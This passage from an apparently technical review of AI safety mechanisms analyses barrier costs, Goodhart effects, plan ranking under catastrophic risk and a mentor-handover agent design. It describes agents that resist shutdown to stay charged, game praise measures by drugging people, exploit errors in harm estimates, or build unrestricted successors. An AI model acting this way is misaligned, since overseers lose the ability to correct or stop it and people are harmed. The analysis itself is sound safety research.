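Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, apply a similar idea to how often an agent repeats an act. Hormesis is a response in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. In their model each act brings a short benefit and then a longer negative after-effect, as in a psychological theory of how people respond to pleasure. If the acts follow one another quickly, the after-effects pile up. At a steady rate of f acts per minute, utility settles at

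U(f) = (f/0.02)²/(1 + (f/0.02)²) − 3(f/0.004)²/(c² + (f/0.004)²),

where c controls how soon the after-effects take hold.

They simulated an agent that makes paperclips for a small office. With c = 9.2, they report that the best rate is about 0.015 clips per minute, roughly one an hour, and that utility is negative above about 0.025. The formula gives lower values for these two rates, about 0.006 and 0.009. For a single batch, they used c = 12.4 and found a best size of 5 clips and a limit of 12.

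In both cases Henry and colleagues chose c to produce the number of clips the office needed. The simulations therefore show that the curve can reproduce a known limit, but not that it can find an unknown one. For a new kind of act, the agent would use the constants from similar acts, or ask a human if nothing was similar enough. Henry and colleagues haven't tested this on a trained agent.

The curve is far weaker than a barrier when used as a cost. At high rates the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches 3, so utility never falls below −2. At one clip per minute it is −1.996. An agent at that rate would lose less than a further 0.004 by turning the whole planet into paperclips, and any reward above 2 would outweigh the entire cost, as with a squashed barrier. A designer could avoid this by treating the limit as a ban instead of a cost. But the limit counts repetitions, so it would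 not stop an agent from building an enormous paperclip factory in a single act.

### Errors in the measured margin

No instrument measures how close an agent is to harming someone the way a sensor measures a robot's distance to a wall, so a designer would probably train a network on human judgments to estimate it. LeCun's 2022 position paper suggests, for example, that an agent's cost could fall when people nearby are joyful or praise it. An agent might do very well on both measures by keeping those people drugged. Such errors are more likely to matter when the planner is capable, because it compares many plans and favours those whose cost the network underestimates.

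Suppose every available plan is unsafe, with a true margin of −1, and measuring each plan's margin adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each plan then has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of looking safe, but among 10,000 plans the chance that at least one looks safe is about 99 per cent. An infinite barrier doesn't stop the agent from choosing that plan, because its measured margin is positive.

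The designer can require a reserve, such as a measured margin of at least 0.5. The chance that any of the 10,000 plans passes then falls to 0.3 per cent, but only because large Gaussian errors are rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an error above t might fall only as 1/t². If single plans still looked safe as often as before, the same reserve would lower the chance that any plan passes only from 99 per cent to 85 per cent.

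Tail weight is also central to recent theorems on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these theorems to advanced AI. More optimisation keeps helping if the gap between the measure and the true goal has a thinner tail than the goal itself, but it eventually makes the true outcome worse if the gap's tail is heavy enough. The theorems cover only certain families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default. Nobody can calculate the turning point in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal. They therefore call for limiting optimisation itself, for example by stopping training early.

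A barrier could help provide such a limit by keeping the agent in situations where people have tested the measure, much as a barrier Lyapunov function keeps a network's inputs in the region where the network's estimates are reliable. The agent would then have to give up most new approaches, including good ones.

Even if the measure is correct, it may not control how a trained agent behaves. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why training never fully achieves its objective: the network can't represent the best solution exactly, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best parameters. With a log barrier, an agent that falls slightly short of the objective can still enter dangerous states. Suppose the margin is never above 1 and a trained agent's average log barrier cost is 0.1. A margin of 0.001 has a cost of 6.9, so the agent could be that close to the edge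 in as many as 0.1/6.9, or 1.4 per cent, of the states it visits. With an inverse barrier, shifted so that its cost is zero at a margin of 1, the same average would allow this in only 0.01 per cent of states.

LeCun's design avoids part of this problem, because the planner evaluates the guardrail at every decision instead of relying on behavior learned in training. But the planner depends on learned perception and a learned world model. If they wrongly predict that a plan is harmless, the guardrail cost will be low.

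A barrier around the wrong set can do more damage than a finite cost. LeCun's position paper lists low energy reserves among the conditions a robot should find costly. If a designer made that cost a barrier, with battery charge as the margin, the agent would have an unlimited incentive to stay charged, even when its owner wanted to switch it off. Other goals could outweigh a finite cost. LeCun's comparison with aircraft suggests that engineers would find and correct such mistakes through testing. That is reasonable as long as people can still switch the agent off and change its costs, but this mistake would give the agent a reason to stop them.

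### Ranking plans under infinite cost

Suppose plan A breaks a guardrail with probability 10⁻¹² and plan B with probability 10⁻³. Under an infinite barrier, both plans have infinite expected cost, as every policy did under Gaussian exploration noise, so minimizing expected cost does not favor A. With a finite penalty of 10⁶ per violation, the expected loss is 10⁻⁶ for A and 1,000 for B.

In LeCun's slides, an agent may plan for the worst case instead of the average, but the two plans still tie if the outcomes it considers for each include a violation. A planner that samples possible futures may break the tie by chance. With 1,000 samples, it misses B's violation 37 per cent of the time and then treats B as safe.

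A finite loss restores the ranking, but, like a squashed barrier, it allows a large enough reward to outweigh a violation, so the designer has to set the loss high enough for the largest possible reward. If B yields 9 more units of reward than A, the agent chooses B whenever the loss is below about 9,000.

To avoid deciding how much reward justifies a given risk, a designer could have the agent minimise the probability of a violation first and use reward only to break ties. The agent would then choose the safer option however much reward the other offered. Because exact ties are rare, reward would hardly ever affect its choices. If a robot's chance of a violation is 1.0 × 10⁻¹² when it stands still and 1.1 × 10⁻¹² when it brings a patient medicine, it stands still. The rule can also lead to frantic activity. If one more inspection of its safeguards lowers the chance by 10⁻¹⁵, the robot inspects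 them again, however much reward it gives up by doing so.

A threshold avoids this paralysis by letting the agent pursue reward freely among plans whose chance of a violation is below, say, 10⁻⁹. But a billion independent plans at that level carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation, so the limit would have to apply to the agent's whole working life, not to each plan separately. The agent also can't estimate such small chances reliably. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that its world model is wrong in a way that makes plan A fail half the time. A's real chance of a violation is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its expected loss is 50, not 10⁻⁶.

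*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests one response to a wrong model. The agents repeatedly choose between options, and in some worlds a high-reward option is a trap. A standard Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and ranks each option by its value in whichever family of worlds, safe or risky, is worse for that option. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's beliefs reflected this, the two agents behaved almost identically. When its beliefs wrongly favoured safe worlds, the Bayesian agent kept choosing the trap and had a high rate of catastrophes. Worst-case ranking still needs a finite loss, because an infinite loss makes all plans that could lead to it equally bad.

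### A large finite loss and a mentor

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) combine a large finite loss with a handover to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted policy. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates these weights as it gains experience. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring a reward of −L.

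At each step t the agent follows these rules:

1. If the best average future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less, is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With a probability of t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it.
3. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Rule 1 makes the agent hand over control even when the danger looks improbable. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. This is −1 or lower when q is at least 2/(L + 1), a threshold of 0.2 per cent for L = 999 and two in a million for L = 999,999.

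In the safety proof, E is an event that has never happened. For every world that fits the agent's experience, there is a twin world that is identical until E happens and gives a reward of −L forever afterwards. The agent's experience can't rule out the twin, and the twin's program is longer only by the K bits needed to describe E, plus a constant, so the agent must give it some weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), for a fixed constant C, an action that triggers E for the first time would lower the expected reward to −1 or below. The agent never takes such an action under rule 3, because it uses that rule only when a better action is available, so only a mentor can be the first to trigger E.

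This design's guarantee covers every event with a short enough description, provided a program can decide whether the event has happened. No one has to measure a margin or list the dangerous events. But each extra bit of description doubles the required L. Ignoring the constant, a 20-bit description requires an L of about a million, and a 100-bit description requires about 10³⁰. A description of a real catastrophe would probably be much longer.

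But L can't be infinite. As L grows, the probability of −L needed to trigger a handover to a mentor shrinks toward zero. The agent never completely rules out −L, so in the limit a mentor would choose every action, and the system would be as safe as its mentors but no more capable.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, but the proof gives little indication of when. Its bound on the total shortfall over T steps includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which for L = 10⁶ exceeds the greatest possible shortfall until about step 10³⁸. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors still choose about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

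The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it won't be the first to achieve a result that has a short description but is beyond the mentors' abilities. Once a mentor has triggered a dangerous event, the protection against repeating it is weaker. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and they report no experiments. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.

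*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (October 2026) studies agents whose world model is a learned predictor. An approximate prediction leads to the same handover decision as the exact one if the expected reward is far enough from the threshold, and the paper derives the required distance. It also gives a counterexample in which preserving these decisions doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the event. Researchers have yet to verify the assumptions for trained agents.
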